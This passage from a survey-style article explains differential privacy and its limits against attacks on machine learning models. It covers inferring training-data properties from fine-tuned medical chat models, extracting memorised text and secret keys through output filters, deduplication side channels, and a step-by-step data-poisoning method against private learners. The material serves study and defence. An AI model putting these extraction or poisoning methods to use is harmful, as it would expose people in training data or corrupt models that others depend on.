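By this measure, most of their attacks revealed less information than two records would. Suri and colleagues therefore thought the attacks known at the time were unlikely to be a serious privacy risk in most cases.

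The formula understates leakage because it uses an upper limit on how much an attacker could learn from n records. For example, the newer attack on the census model distinguished training sets with 50% women from those with 20% with an accuracy of 89.8%, which the formula equates to 2.1 records. Someone who drew records at random and counted the women would need 16 to match that accuracy. Sixteen records are still a tiny part of a training set with thousands, so the doubts remain reasonable for this model.

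Other models leaked far more. Suri and Evans attacked a model that estimates a patient's age from a hand x-ray, and they inferred the share of girls in its training set as accurately as if they had seen a random sample of about 270 records. They could not explain why this dataset leaked so much more than the others, so a developer cannot assume that a new model will leak little.

Nearly all of these attacks also require the attacker to have data that closely resembles the target's, and Suri and colleagues accept that real attackers will often lack it. An attack on a model that generates text can work without such data.

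### A language model trained on patients' conversations

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) attacked language models fine-tuned (trained further) on ChatDoctor, a dataset of written exchanges between patients and doctors. They used Llama 1, Pythia and Llama 3, three open models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven or eight billion parameters each.

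They fine-tuned each model in two ways, either to write only the doctor's answer to a given question or to write the whole conversation, including the patient's part. To test whether an attacker could infer patients' gender, they built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three sets for each share.

The simpler attack needs nothing but the ability to send prompts to the model.

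1. Send an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and let the model continue. Huang and colleagues used three prompts and generated 2,000 texts from each.
2. Have another language model label the patient in each text as female, male or unclear.
3. Discard the unclear texts and calculate the share of women in the rest.

The second attack, which uses shadow models, is meant for an attacker who knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has similar conversations from another source.

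1. Build training sets with 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% women, and fine-tune five or six shadow models for each share.
2. Generate about 100,000 texts per prompt from each shadow model, and record how often each word appears.
3. Select the words whose frequency best predicts the share of women, and train a small model to make the prediction.
4. Measure the same word frequencies in the target's output and apply the small model.

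The selected words included "he", "his", "her" and "female" for Llama 1 models that had learned whole conversations, and "ovaries", "spotting" and "scanty" for those that had learned only answers.

The table shows how far the estimates were from the true share of women, in percentage points, averaged over the three shares. An attacker who ignored the model and always guessed 50% would be off by 13.3 points on average.

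| Model | Whole conversations: generated text | Whole conversations: word frequencies | Answers only: generated text | Answers only: word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

When the models had learned whole conversations, both attacks worked well. An average error of one point is typical of a survey with more than 1,000 respondents, so the attacker learned about as much from the generated text as from a large random sample of the 6,500 conversations. The attacker had no such conversations and no list of candidate shares. For Llama 3, 500 generated texts were enough to get the error below two points. Asking the model directly what percentage of patients were women was little or no better than always guessing 50%.

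Models that had learned only answers were much safer. The generated-text attack did worse than always guessing 50%, because these models had not learned to write like the patients in the data. They still invented patients as they had after their original training, when 63% to 68% of those patients were women. Word frequencies gave better estimates for the two Llama models, but the attacker had to know which model the developer had started from. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 1 with shadow models built from Llama 3, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20 for training sets with 30% or 70% women.

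Medical conditions were easier to infer from models that had learned only the doctors' answers, since doctors mention the conditions there. Huang and colleagues used 50,000 conversations, of which 5.1% concerned mental disorders, 12.7% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth. With Llama 3, the generated-text attack's estimates of these shares were off by 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively, for models that had learned whole conversations, and by 1.4, 1.8 and 7.7 points for those that had learned only answers. The childbirth errors are large relative to the true share. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to write about pregnancy and abortion.

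### Resampling the training data

Huang and colleagues observe that an organisation usually needs to hide only a few facts, which often have little to do with the model's purpose. For example, a customer service model can work without data on how much the customers earn. But even facts irrelevant to the task can leak. Suri and colleagues trained a model to detect open mouths in photographs, then tried to infer the share of people in the training set with wavy hair, which had almost no correlation with open mouths. An attacker who saw only the model's predictions was right 62% of the time, while one who had its parameters was right 86% of the time.

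A developer who knows which fact to hide can remove it from the training data. If 7,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are women, the hospital can delete 4,000 of the women's records at random and train on 3,000 women and 3,000 men. In Suri and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the attack's average accuracy from 82.5% to 57% for the census model and from 99.8% to 59% for the x-ray model, and hardly affected the models' overall performance on their tasks.

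Those averages hide some harm to particular groups. In the x-ray data, resampling changed the model's precision by as much as 20%, raising it for some groups and lowering it for others. Resampling also wastes data and becomes harder with each additional fact the developer wants to hide.

An attacker who knows about the defence can do better. When Suri and colleagues let the attacker resample the shadow models' data in the same way, the attack's accuracy for the census model rose from 57% to 80%. One possible clue is the training set's size, because deleting records shrinks it. The hospital could remove that clue by always training on the same number of women and men, whatever its original data look like, but it would have to discard even more records.

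### Privacy definitions that name the secret

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework (2014) generalises DP so that an organisation can state what it wants to hide. It has three parts:

- a set of secrets, such as "40% of the patients are women" and "60% of the patients are women"
- a list of pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
- a set Θ of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data.

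An algorithm M satisfies the definition if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every listed pair of secrets s and s′, and every output w,

Pr[M(D) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) = w | s′, θ] + δ.

*Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains that DP is the special case in which the pairs are neighbouring datasets and Θ contains every distribution. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) states that if δ = 0, the output can raise the odds of one secret over the other by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε = 0.1, an attacker who initially thinks the training set is equally likely to be 40% or 60% women can therefore be at most 52.5% sure of either after seeing the output. For the same question, the group privacy bound was a factor of e^200.

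This protection can require a lot of noise. To publish the number of women, the hospital would need noise with an average size of 2,000 divided by 0.1, or 20,000, for a dataset of only 10,000 patients. Less sensitive statistics need less noise. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes this flexibility to reveal some features while keeping the sensitive ones hidden as the framework's main difference from DP.

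Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many patients have diabetes, and believes that 10% of women and 12% of men have it. It would expect 1,120 cases if 40% of the patients are women and 1,080 if 60% are. If we ignore chance variation in these numbers, noise with an average size of 400 is enough for ε = 0.1. This guarantee depends on the hospital's belief about the rates, whereas DP needs no assumptions about the data. If the true rates are 5% for women and 15% for men, the expected numbers are 1,100 and 900, and the same noise gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 0.5.

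*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) applies the Pufferfish framework to facts about whole datasets. It defines one guarantee for properties of a particular dataset, such as a hospital's mortality rate, and another for the distribution the data came from. According to *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023), the first guarantee assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution. *Attribute Privacy* provides algorithms that meet its definitions, but developers still have no practical version for training machine learning models, according to Huang and colleagues (2026). Their paper and another from the same year propose ways to alter a model after its main training.

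### Hiding the secret with alignment training

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that developers normally apply to make language models helpful or less toxic. The defence trains a finished model to generate text in which women make up a share the developer chooses, such as 50%, and does not need the original training data.

The two methods tested were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. If the model writes about too few women, the developer marks texts about women as preferred. GRPO has the model generate a batch of texts, scores each one, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here, a text scores 1 if it moves the batch towards the chosen share and 0 otherwise, and training stops once the share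 is close enough.

On Llama 1 models that had learned whole ChatDoctor conversations, the generated-text attack had an error of 3.5 points without a defence, 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO. Both defences barely changed the quality of the models' medical answers. The word-frequency attack was more accurate against them, with errors of 6.9 points for DPO and 8.2 for GRPO, compared with 3.3 without a defence. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. Resampling the training data raised the word-frequency attack's error to 13.4 points, so it hid the secret better than DPO or GRPO.

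DPO's error of 17.4 points overstates the protection it gives. The attacker's estimates were on average only 4.3 points from the 50% target. Both averages can be right only if the correction usually overshot, so that models trained on 30% women wrote about women more than half the time, and models trained on 70% women did so less than half the time. An attacker who knew this could use the overshoot to guess which kind of training set the developer had.

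The defence was also weaker for prompts not used in the alignment training. With four new prompts, the attack's estimates were off by 11.7 points for DPO and 7.6 for GRPO. The developer has to know the secret, label generated texts for it and anticipate how attackers will prompt the model. Even then, the method has no guarantee. Huang and colleagues warn that organisations could also use it to hide biases in their training data that ought to be public.

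### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, uses a fairness rule called equalized odds. Among people with the same true label, a model that satisfies the rule makes positive predictions at the same rate for each group. For example, a lender's model would approve equal shares of the creditworthy women and the creditworthy men, and likewise for applicants who are not creditworthy. Let Δ be the largest difference between the groups' rates, and let W measure how much the groups' shares differ between the two candidate distributions. Naidu's bound is

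advantage ≤ Δ · W.

Suppose the model approves 50% of creditworthy men and 40% of creditworthy women. If women make up 40% of the creditworthy applicants, it approves 46% of them overall, and if women make up 60%, it approves 44%. The 2-point difference is the 10-point gap in approval rates multiplied by the 20-point change in the share of women. If the model approves creditworthy men and women at the same rate, the difference disappears.

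The proof equates the attacker's advantage with this difference in a single model's approval rates. In Suri and Evans's game, though, the attacker must distinguish models trained on different data. Two models could each treat women and men equally but still differ in how many people they approve, and an attacker with shadow models might detect that difference. Naidu did not test the defence against attackers who train classifiers on the outputs or parameters of shadow models, and lists this as a limitation.

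In Naidu's experiments, the original training set contained only one group, such as men. The developer then fine-tuned the model on the other group, adding a penalty for unequal treatment and mixing in some of the original records so that the model would not forget them. An attacker could use the difference in the model's accuracy between the two groups as a clue about the original training set, and Naidu counted any difference below 10 points as undetectable. For a model that predicts income, the difference fell from 14.3 to 2.5 points between men and women, and from 15.3 to 3.7 between white and non-white people. For a model of creditworthiness, it fell from 14.0 to 6.0. The other three differences in the main results were below 10 points before fine-tuning, and one, for a model that predicts reoffending, rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

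The method requires labelled data from the group that the original training set lacked, and a developer may not have such data. Naidu recommends using at least a fifth as many records as the original set contains. With fewer, the fine-tuning may be too weak to remove the difference.

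## A language model whose guarantee covers one text sequence at a time

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. Its developers used DP throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Anyone can download the parameters and attack them for as long as they like. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

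No larger language model pretrained with DP seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters but names only VaultGemma as privately pretrained. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale.

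### Half a million sequences per step

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as the 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They then ran DP-SGD for 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per step, so the training used each sequence about four times.

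The batches had to be this large to outweigh the noise, whose standard deviation in each coordinate was 0.61 times the clipping length regardless of batch size. When the algorithm divides the noisy sum by half a million, the noise becomes small compared with what the sequences have in common but still hides any single sequence. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without DP.

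The δ is roughly one divided by the number of records, since 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. The usual advice is to keep δ far below that.

### What the model lost

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three rows, from the technical report, show the percentage of correct answers. The last two come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had each model write encyclopedia articles on given topics and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

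| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

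Google says private training now produces a model about as useful as a non-private one from five years earlier. GPT-2 and VaultGemma did equally well on the science articles, which suggests that this is fair, since VaultGemma had probably seen the articles in training and GPT-2 could not have, because Wikipedia's editors wrote them after 2020. DP may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which also had a newer training recipe. However, a Gemma 2 model with VaultGemma's training data and twice its parameters was right about as often as Gemma 3.

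Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model makes up false facts in place of the rare facts it failed to learn. When they fine-tuned another model with DP, the noise spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, and some of the added words made the sentence false.

### A diagnosis in twenty sequences

Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that if only one training sequence contains a fact, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to supply it. A model has to learn from repetition to pick up well-known facts, such as the capital of France. But DP-SGD does not distinguish these from private facts that happen to appear in many places.

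Suppose a woman writes about her illness on a patients' forum, and 20 training sequences end up containing her name and diagnosis. Suppose a model trained without these sequences would have a one in a million chance of naming the diagnosis when prompted with her name. If only one sequence contained them, the guarantee would limit the chance to 7.4 in a million. With five sequences the limit rises to 2.2%, and with seven it exceeds 100%. For all 20, the group privacy formula gives ε = 40. With 13 or more sequences, even the formula's δ term is greater than 1, so the inequality permits any result.

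VaultGemma's guarantee does not rule out the model revealing the diagnosis, though this doesn't show that it would. Some of the repetition came from Google, which sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so a short document that appears in seven sequences has ε = 14, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 million.

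The developers also tested the finished model for memorisation. They took about a million passages from across the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) point out that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that appear once, which language models rarely memorise anyway. They ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage,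 VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. In one case it supplied the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string that no model could predict from the context.

The two tests do not conflict, because the guarantee is weak for repeated text. They show that DP reduced the copying of common passages by only about 30%. Two of the examples Diwan and colleagues published are boilerplate code, whose disclosure harms nobody. They could not check how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's own training data. They also sent the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is" and twice got details that matched a real person, but they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

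### Examples, users and facts

A developer can better protect people who appear many times in the data by making the user the unit of privacy. The training algorithm then computes one combined update from everything a user wrote, clips it, and adds enough noise to hide it. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this with about 80,000 emails from the energy company Enron, written by 148 users, or 540 each on average. If the guarantee were ε = 2 for a single email, the guarantee for all of an average user's emails would be ε of about 1,080. A user-level guarantee of ε = 2 covers all of a user's emails together, however many they sent.

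The drawback is that the noise now has to hide one contribution among 148 instead of one among 80,000. If each step used all the data, the noise would be about 540 times larger relative to the sum. Companies with millions of users can tolerate this more easily than a hospital or a small firm can.

Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level privacy where the data clearly belong to particular users. Web text is often hard to assign to users because people post under several names, quote each other and write anonymously, which is one reason VaultGemma's developers chose sequences. Even if every author were known, user-level privacy would not be enough to protect someone whom several other people write about. If 20 friends each mention the woman's diagnosis once, the guarantee protects each friend's contribution and gives her the same ε = 40 as before.

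She would be better protected if the unit were the fact itself, so that neighbouring datasets differed in every sentence that reveals her diagnosis. A developer would then have to find all those sentences, including paraphrases and hints. They would also have to decide which facts to protect, because protecting every fact this way would prevent the model from learning any. DP does not solve these problems, which developers also face when they try to remove personal information before training.

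### Records that resemble one another

Repeated facts are one case of a wider problem with related records, which is also why the attacks described earlier that Humphries and colleagues tested could identify members despite DP. The first version of their paper had a blunter title, *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*. A developer may not notice the weakness. Much better performance on training data than on new data is a common warning sign of membership leakage, but the models in these experiments showed no such gap.

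According to Humphries and colleagues, Tschantz and colleagues reply that DP was never claimed to stop anyone from learning and using correlations. This is right, because the bound covers a change to one record, and a dataset of one hospital's patients differs from a dataset of other people by thousands of records.

Text sequences are often related in this way. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether VaultGemma's training data included one page of a confidential report. If the whole report was in the data, it filled perhaps 20 sequences, and the attacker can test for all of them. If only the one page could have been included or left out and the rest of the data is fixed, ε = 2 limits the attacker's advantage to 0.76. If the pages were either all included or all left out, the relevant ε is 40, which gives no useful limit. Making the whole document the unit of privacy would restore the protection,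 but documents by different people at one company would still be related.

### Filters before and after training

DP-SGD's guarantee applies to the records as they enter the training loop. Developers usually process the data first, and *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this processing. Its clearest example is deduplication, which removes identical or very similar records. Deduplication usually reduces memorisation, and earlier work had recommended combining it with DP.

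The attacker chooses a target image and adds 256 altered copies to the training data. Each copy is similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but no two copies are similar enough to count as duplicates of each other. If the target is in the data, the deduplication program removes the copies, and otherwise they all stay. One person's decision to contribute an image therefore changes 256 of the records that DP-SGD receives, and the attacker only has to find out whether the model learned the copies.

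Debenedetti and colleagues trained 128 models on small photographs in this way and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. Where the standard analysis gave ε of 1, 1.5 and 3, the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The analysis of DP-SGD was correct, but it left out the deduplication step, which has high sensitivity. A valid guarantee for the system would have to include that step.

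Filters on a model's output can leak even more. Some developers block any output that matches the training data word for word. To test whether a guessed text is in the training data, an attacker repeats it many times in a prompt, so that any capable model would continue the pattern. If the model doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the text. Debenedetti and colleagues put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys into such a filter and recovered about 90% of them one token at a time, with about 340,000 queries on average. The language model had never trained on the keys, and training it with DP would have made no difference, because the filter checks output against the raw data every time it runs.

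VaultGemma's guarantee has similar limits. Google filtered the documents for personal information and unsafe content before training, and the guarantee applies to sequences as they stood after sampling and packing, so it does not cover any effect one document had on how the developers' programs selected or divided the others. It also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google had built earlier without DP. A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain rare strings from the data used to build it, and GPT-2's includes several Reddit usernames. This matters little for public text, but a vocabulary built from medical records could expose patients' names.

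### Pretraining on public data

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model with DP. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to pretrain on public data without DP and then fine-tune on the sensitive data with DP. The model learns the general structure of language or images during pretraining, so it has much less to learn during the noisy fine-tuning steps.

Pretraining on web images can make a private model much more accurate. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives figures for ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The best private model trained only on ImageNet was right 39.4% of the time at ε = 8. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as accurate as the best model trained on ImageNet without privacy.

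Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such a model private. It gives the pretraining data "absolutely no privacy", and data that anyone can download may still be personal. A researcher puts a phone number on a paper so that readers can ask about the work. Other people upload photographs and documents without the consent of the person in them. If a "privacy-preserving" model later repeats these details, its developer can only answer that they were not in the data considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources or on data whose owners have consented, but most of the benefit of pretraining so far has come from huge, uncurated collections.

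They also doubt that the benchmarks reflect sensitive tasks. In one common test, researchers pretrain a model on ImageNet and fine-tune it privately on CIFAR-10. All ten CIFAR-10 categories appear in ImageNet, so the model has little left to learn from the private data. Medical images are much less similar to images on the web, and without fine-tuning, a model that did well on ordinary photographs was only slightly better than chance at one medical task.

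Public pretraining may also affect how much the private data leak. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with one billion parameters on several datasets and ran membership attacks on the results. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is blind guessing. At ε = 8, the strongest attack averaged 0.78 on text that resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 on text that did not. Text that had been in the pretraining data leaked no more than new text of the same kind. They conclude that similarity to the pretraining data is an important risk factor, but the difference is modest and it reversed for one of the four fine-tuning methods.

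VaultGemma avoids the main objection because its guarantee also covers its web data. But the guarantee applies to one text sequence at a time, so it gives little protection to a phone number copied across many websites.

### Guesses from a prompt

A language model can also reveal things about people whose text was never in any training set. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and prompted nine language models to infer each writer's age, sex, location, income, occupation and other attributes. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

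The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. The researchers labelled the profiles by hand, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time. They could still infer personal details after a commercial anonymisation tool had processed the text, because they used dialect and context that the tool left in place.

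These were the leading models of 2023. Current models are far more capable and may exceed 85%. Anonymisation is still not a reliable defence. In 2026 Ramesh and colleagues described its simple forms as insufficient, citing several studies from 2024.

Training with DP barely affects this attack. The writer's comments are in the prompt, which the guarantee does not cover. The attack also requires the model to have learned that hook turns are typical of Melbourne, but a private model may learn this too, because thousands of people have written about it. This is the same kind of statistical inference discussed for the warfarin model, except that the attacker needs no special dataset and can ask about anyone who writes online. VaultGemma would probably do worse at it than competing models, but only because it has learned less.

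### Does a large ε promise anything?

VaultGemma's ε of 2 is low for deep learning, where values of 8 or 10 are common. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2021) that the large values used in machine learning guarantee little privacy. The definition supports this claim, since it places almost no limit on membership inference at ε = 8, as shown earlier. Even Tramèr and colleagues, who work on private learning, call ε = 8 a fairly weak guarantee.

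Defenders of differential privacy can answer that ε is an upper limit, calculated for the worst possible record and an attacker who knows all the others, and that the noise protects records far better in practice. Two of the experiments above support this. Without DP, Marek and colleagues' strongest attack scored a perfect 1.00 on text that resembled the pretraining data. At ε = 8 the definition allows a score as high as 0.9997, but the attack scored only 0.78. Even 0.78 probably overstates the leakage, because the attack still scored 0.64 at ε = 0.1, where no attack on independent records could average more than about 0.53. Part of its success must therefore have had another source.

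Ramesh and colleagues tested what a language model can learn when trained with DP. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without DP, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none. If each statement counts as one record, a fact stated 60 times has a group ε of 780 at ε = 13. This guarantee is worthless, yet the model did not learn the fact.

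This is a strong reply to anyone who says that training at a large ε is no better than training without DP, but it does not show that a large ε is a meaningful guarantee by itself. GPT-2's failure to learn ordinary invented facts is weak evidence that an unusual record would be safe, or that the training would withstand an attacker who has prepared the data as Debenedetti and colleagues did. Results also depend on who chooses the test, as VaultGemma's two memorisation rates show. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are therefore right about what a developer can tell the people in the data at ε = 8, although those people are much safer than they would be without the noise, as the defenders argue.

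Developers who want a smaller ε without ruining the model can pretrain on public data, as the ImageNet figures show. The guarantee of ε = 1 then covers the people in the private dataset but not those in the four billion web images used for pretraining.

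## How far a privacy guarantee limits a poisoning attack on simple models

The attackers discussed so far want to extract information from a model. Group privacy also limits attackers who want to change what a model does. In 2019, Ma and colleagues used this older idea to prove a theorem about data poisoning, and tested it on two simple kinds of model.

### Early arguments

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) applied DP to auctions. Bidders may lie about how much they value an item to lower its price. If the auctioneer chooses the price with a private algorithm, one bid has little effect on it, so a bidder gains little by lying. McSherry and Talwar point out that such auctions are also "automatically resilient to coalitions" of bidders who lie together.

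Pai and Roth (2013) give a formula for this in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. If every possible result is given a nonnegative score and k people change what they report, the average score changes by a factor of at most e^(kε). They also mention a drawback. The same limit applies to honest people, so a bidder has little to lose, as well as little to gain, by lying.

A blog post from October 2017, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, proposes DP as a defence for services such as Netflix, where each false account takes the attacker time or money. In its example, about 500,000 users rate 20,000 films, and the average film has 5,000 ratings. If 1% of users worked together, they could give an average film as many ratings as it has from honest users, and DP would not stop so large a group. It would stop a single user from gaining unusual influence, for example by giving every film but one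 a bad rating. The post also raises two objections to this defence, that the attacker chooses how many accounts to create and that a positive δ weakens the guarantee further for large groups.

### The theorem

In the threat model of Ma and colleagues, the attacker knows everything except the random noise drawn during training, and can change at most k records. A cost function C assigns each possible model a number, which is lower the closer the model is to the attacker's goal. For example, if the attacker wants particular parameters, the cost can be half the squared distance between the model's parameters and those.

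Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise the average cost over all the noise the algorithm might draw. Let J(D) be this average for the clean dataset D, and J(D′) the average for the poisoned dataset D′. If C is never negative and δ = 0, then

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof has three steps.

1. Pick any number a ≥ 0 and consider all the models with a cost above a. By the definition of DP, clean training produces such a model with at most e^ε times the probability that training has after one record changes.
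2. Plot the probability of a cost above a for every value of a. The area under this curve equals the average cost. The limit in step 1 holds at every point on the curve, so it also holds for the area, and the clean average is at most e^ε times the average after one change.
3. Repeat this for each of the k records, as in the derivation of group privacy, to get e^(kε).

The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's average cost. To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost requires changing at least seven records, because ln(2)/0.1 is 6.9. The table shows the lower bound as a share of the clean cost.

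| Records changed | Floor at ε = 0.1 | Floor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 7 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.005% | practically zero |

The floor is useful only while k is not much larger than 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, that limit is roughly ten records, regardless of the dataset's size. At ε = 8, a single record can lower the floor to 0.03%.

Some attackers want to make a model's errors as large as possible. Ma and colleagues represent this goal with a negative cost, equal to minus the error, and prove that the attack can increase the average error by a factor of at most e^(kε).

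Developers should apply the theorem to the outcome that is rare on clean data, because this gives a tighter bound. Suppose clean training at ε = 0.1 produces a model that mislabels a certain image 1% of the time, and an attacker changes seven records. If a developer applies the theorem to the 99% chance of a correct label, it guarantees only that this chance stays above 49%. Applying it to the 1% chance of an error guarantees that errors stay at about 2% or below.

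### When δ is positive

The theorem above requires δ = 0, but DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise and has a positive δ. For this case Ma and colleagues assume that the cost never exceeds some maximum, C_max, and prove that

J(D′) ≥ max{e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, 0}, where c = C_max · δ/(e^ε − 1).

This floor can reach zero when δ is positive. If δ = 0, poisoning cannot rule out any set of models that clean training can produce. So if clean training sometimes produces models that the attacker dislikes, poisoned training does too, and the average cost stays above zero. With a positive δ, a set of models that has probability δ on clean data may have probability zero after one record changes. Each further changed record can remove more of the unwanted models, until none remain. The cost needs a maximum because otherwise a rare set of models could account for almost all of the average.

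Suppose an attacker wants to reduce the chance that a model labels an image correctly, which is 99% on clean data, and the model is trained with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The guaranteed lower bound on that chance reaches zero when the attacker poisons 93 records. With δ = 0, the bound for 93 records would be only 0.009%, so a small δ removes only protection that was already negligible.

### An attack on private learners

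Ma and colleagues also designed an attack to measure how much harm poisoned records do in practice. They tested it on logistic regression, which sorts records into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They made each model private in two ways: objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises, and output perturbation, which trains an ordinary model and then adds noise to its parameters. Output perturbation is possible for these simple models because, unlike neural networks, they have a useful bound on how far one record can shift their parameters.

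The attack works as follows.

1. Choose k records to alter. The quick method picks the records for which a small change would lower the cost fastest. The slower method first lets the attacker move every record, with a penalty for moving them far, and picks the k records that moved most.
2. Draw noise from the learner's noise distribution and train a model on the current data.
3. Calculate how a small change to each chosen record would affect that model's cost, and move the records in the direction that lowers it.
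4. If a record has left the range of values that the learner accepts, move it back into the range.
5. Return to step 2 and draw new noise. Most of the experiments used 5,000 rounds.

This is stochastic gradient descent, but the attacker adjusts the data instead of the parameters. Each round uses different noise, so the records gradually come to work well on average. A simpler version ignores the noise and targets the ordinary learner. Combining the slower selection method with an attack on the private learner was generally the most effective.

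In the first set of experiments, the training data were 317 points in a circle, split into two classes by a diagonal line. The attacker wanted to affect how the model classified a second set of 317 points, split by a vertical line. The learner was logistic regression with objective perturbation at ε = 0.1. The table shows the attacker's average cost for three goals, and a lower cost is better for the attacker for every goal.

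| Attacker's goal | 10 records changed | All 317 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors on the second set | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Correct labels on the second set | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameters that match the vertical line | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ten records were too few to reduce the cost significantly. The cost fell steadily as they raised k from 20 to 100.

They then tested the attack on a model that predicts from six measurements whether a patient's spine is abnormal, using medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker picked a small cluster of similar patients with abnormal spines and tried to make the model classify them as normal. At ε = 0.1, altering at most 100 records brought the average cost below 0.69 for both kinds of private learner. A model that gives the two classes equal probability has a cost of 0.69, so a lower cost means that the models'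 average score for these patients favours the wrong diagnosis.

The last dataset described 1,598 red wines by 11 chemical properties and a quality score. The attacker tried to make ridge regression with ε = 1 give one of the worst wines the highest score. Altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, reduced the cost substantially against both private learners. The theorem offers almost no protection against even five altered records, since at ε = 1 the floor it sets is already below 1% of the clean cost.

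### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

The attacks did much less damage than the theorem allows. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes all 317 points could, under the theorem, divide the cost by about 58 trillion. In the experiment, changing all the points instead of ten reduced the cost by 35% for the chosen labels and by 65% for the chosen parameters. In the published version of the paper, Ma and colleagues write that DP seems "a substantially stronger defense in practice than in theory". They suggest that the attack may be too weak, or the theorem may be too pessimistic because it uses only the definition of DP and doesn't account for how the learner works.

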